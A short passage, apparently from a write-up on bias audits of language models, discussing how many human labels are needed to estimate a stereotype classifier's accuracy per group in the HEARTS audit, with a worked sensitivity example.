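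Estimating the classifier's accuracy for each group takes more labels. The HEARTS audit has 150 responses per model for most groups. If 15 of them were stereotypes and the classifier caught 12, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 20 points. But people could label every response, since the whole audit has 16,800 sentences of about ten words each, not many more than the comments Haber and colleagues had people label.
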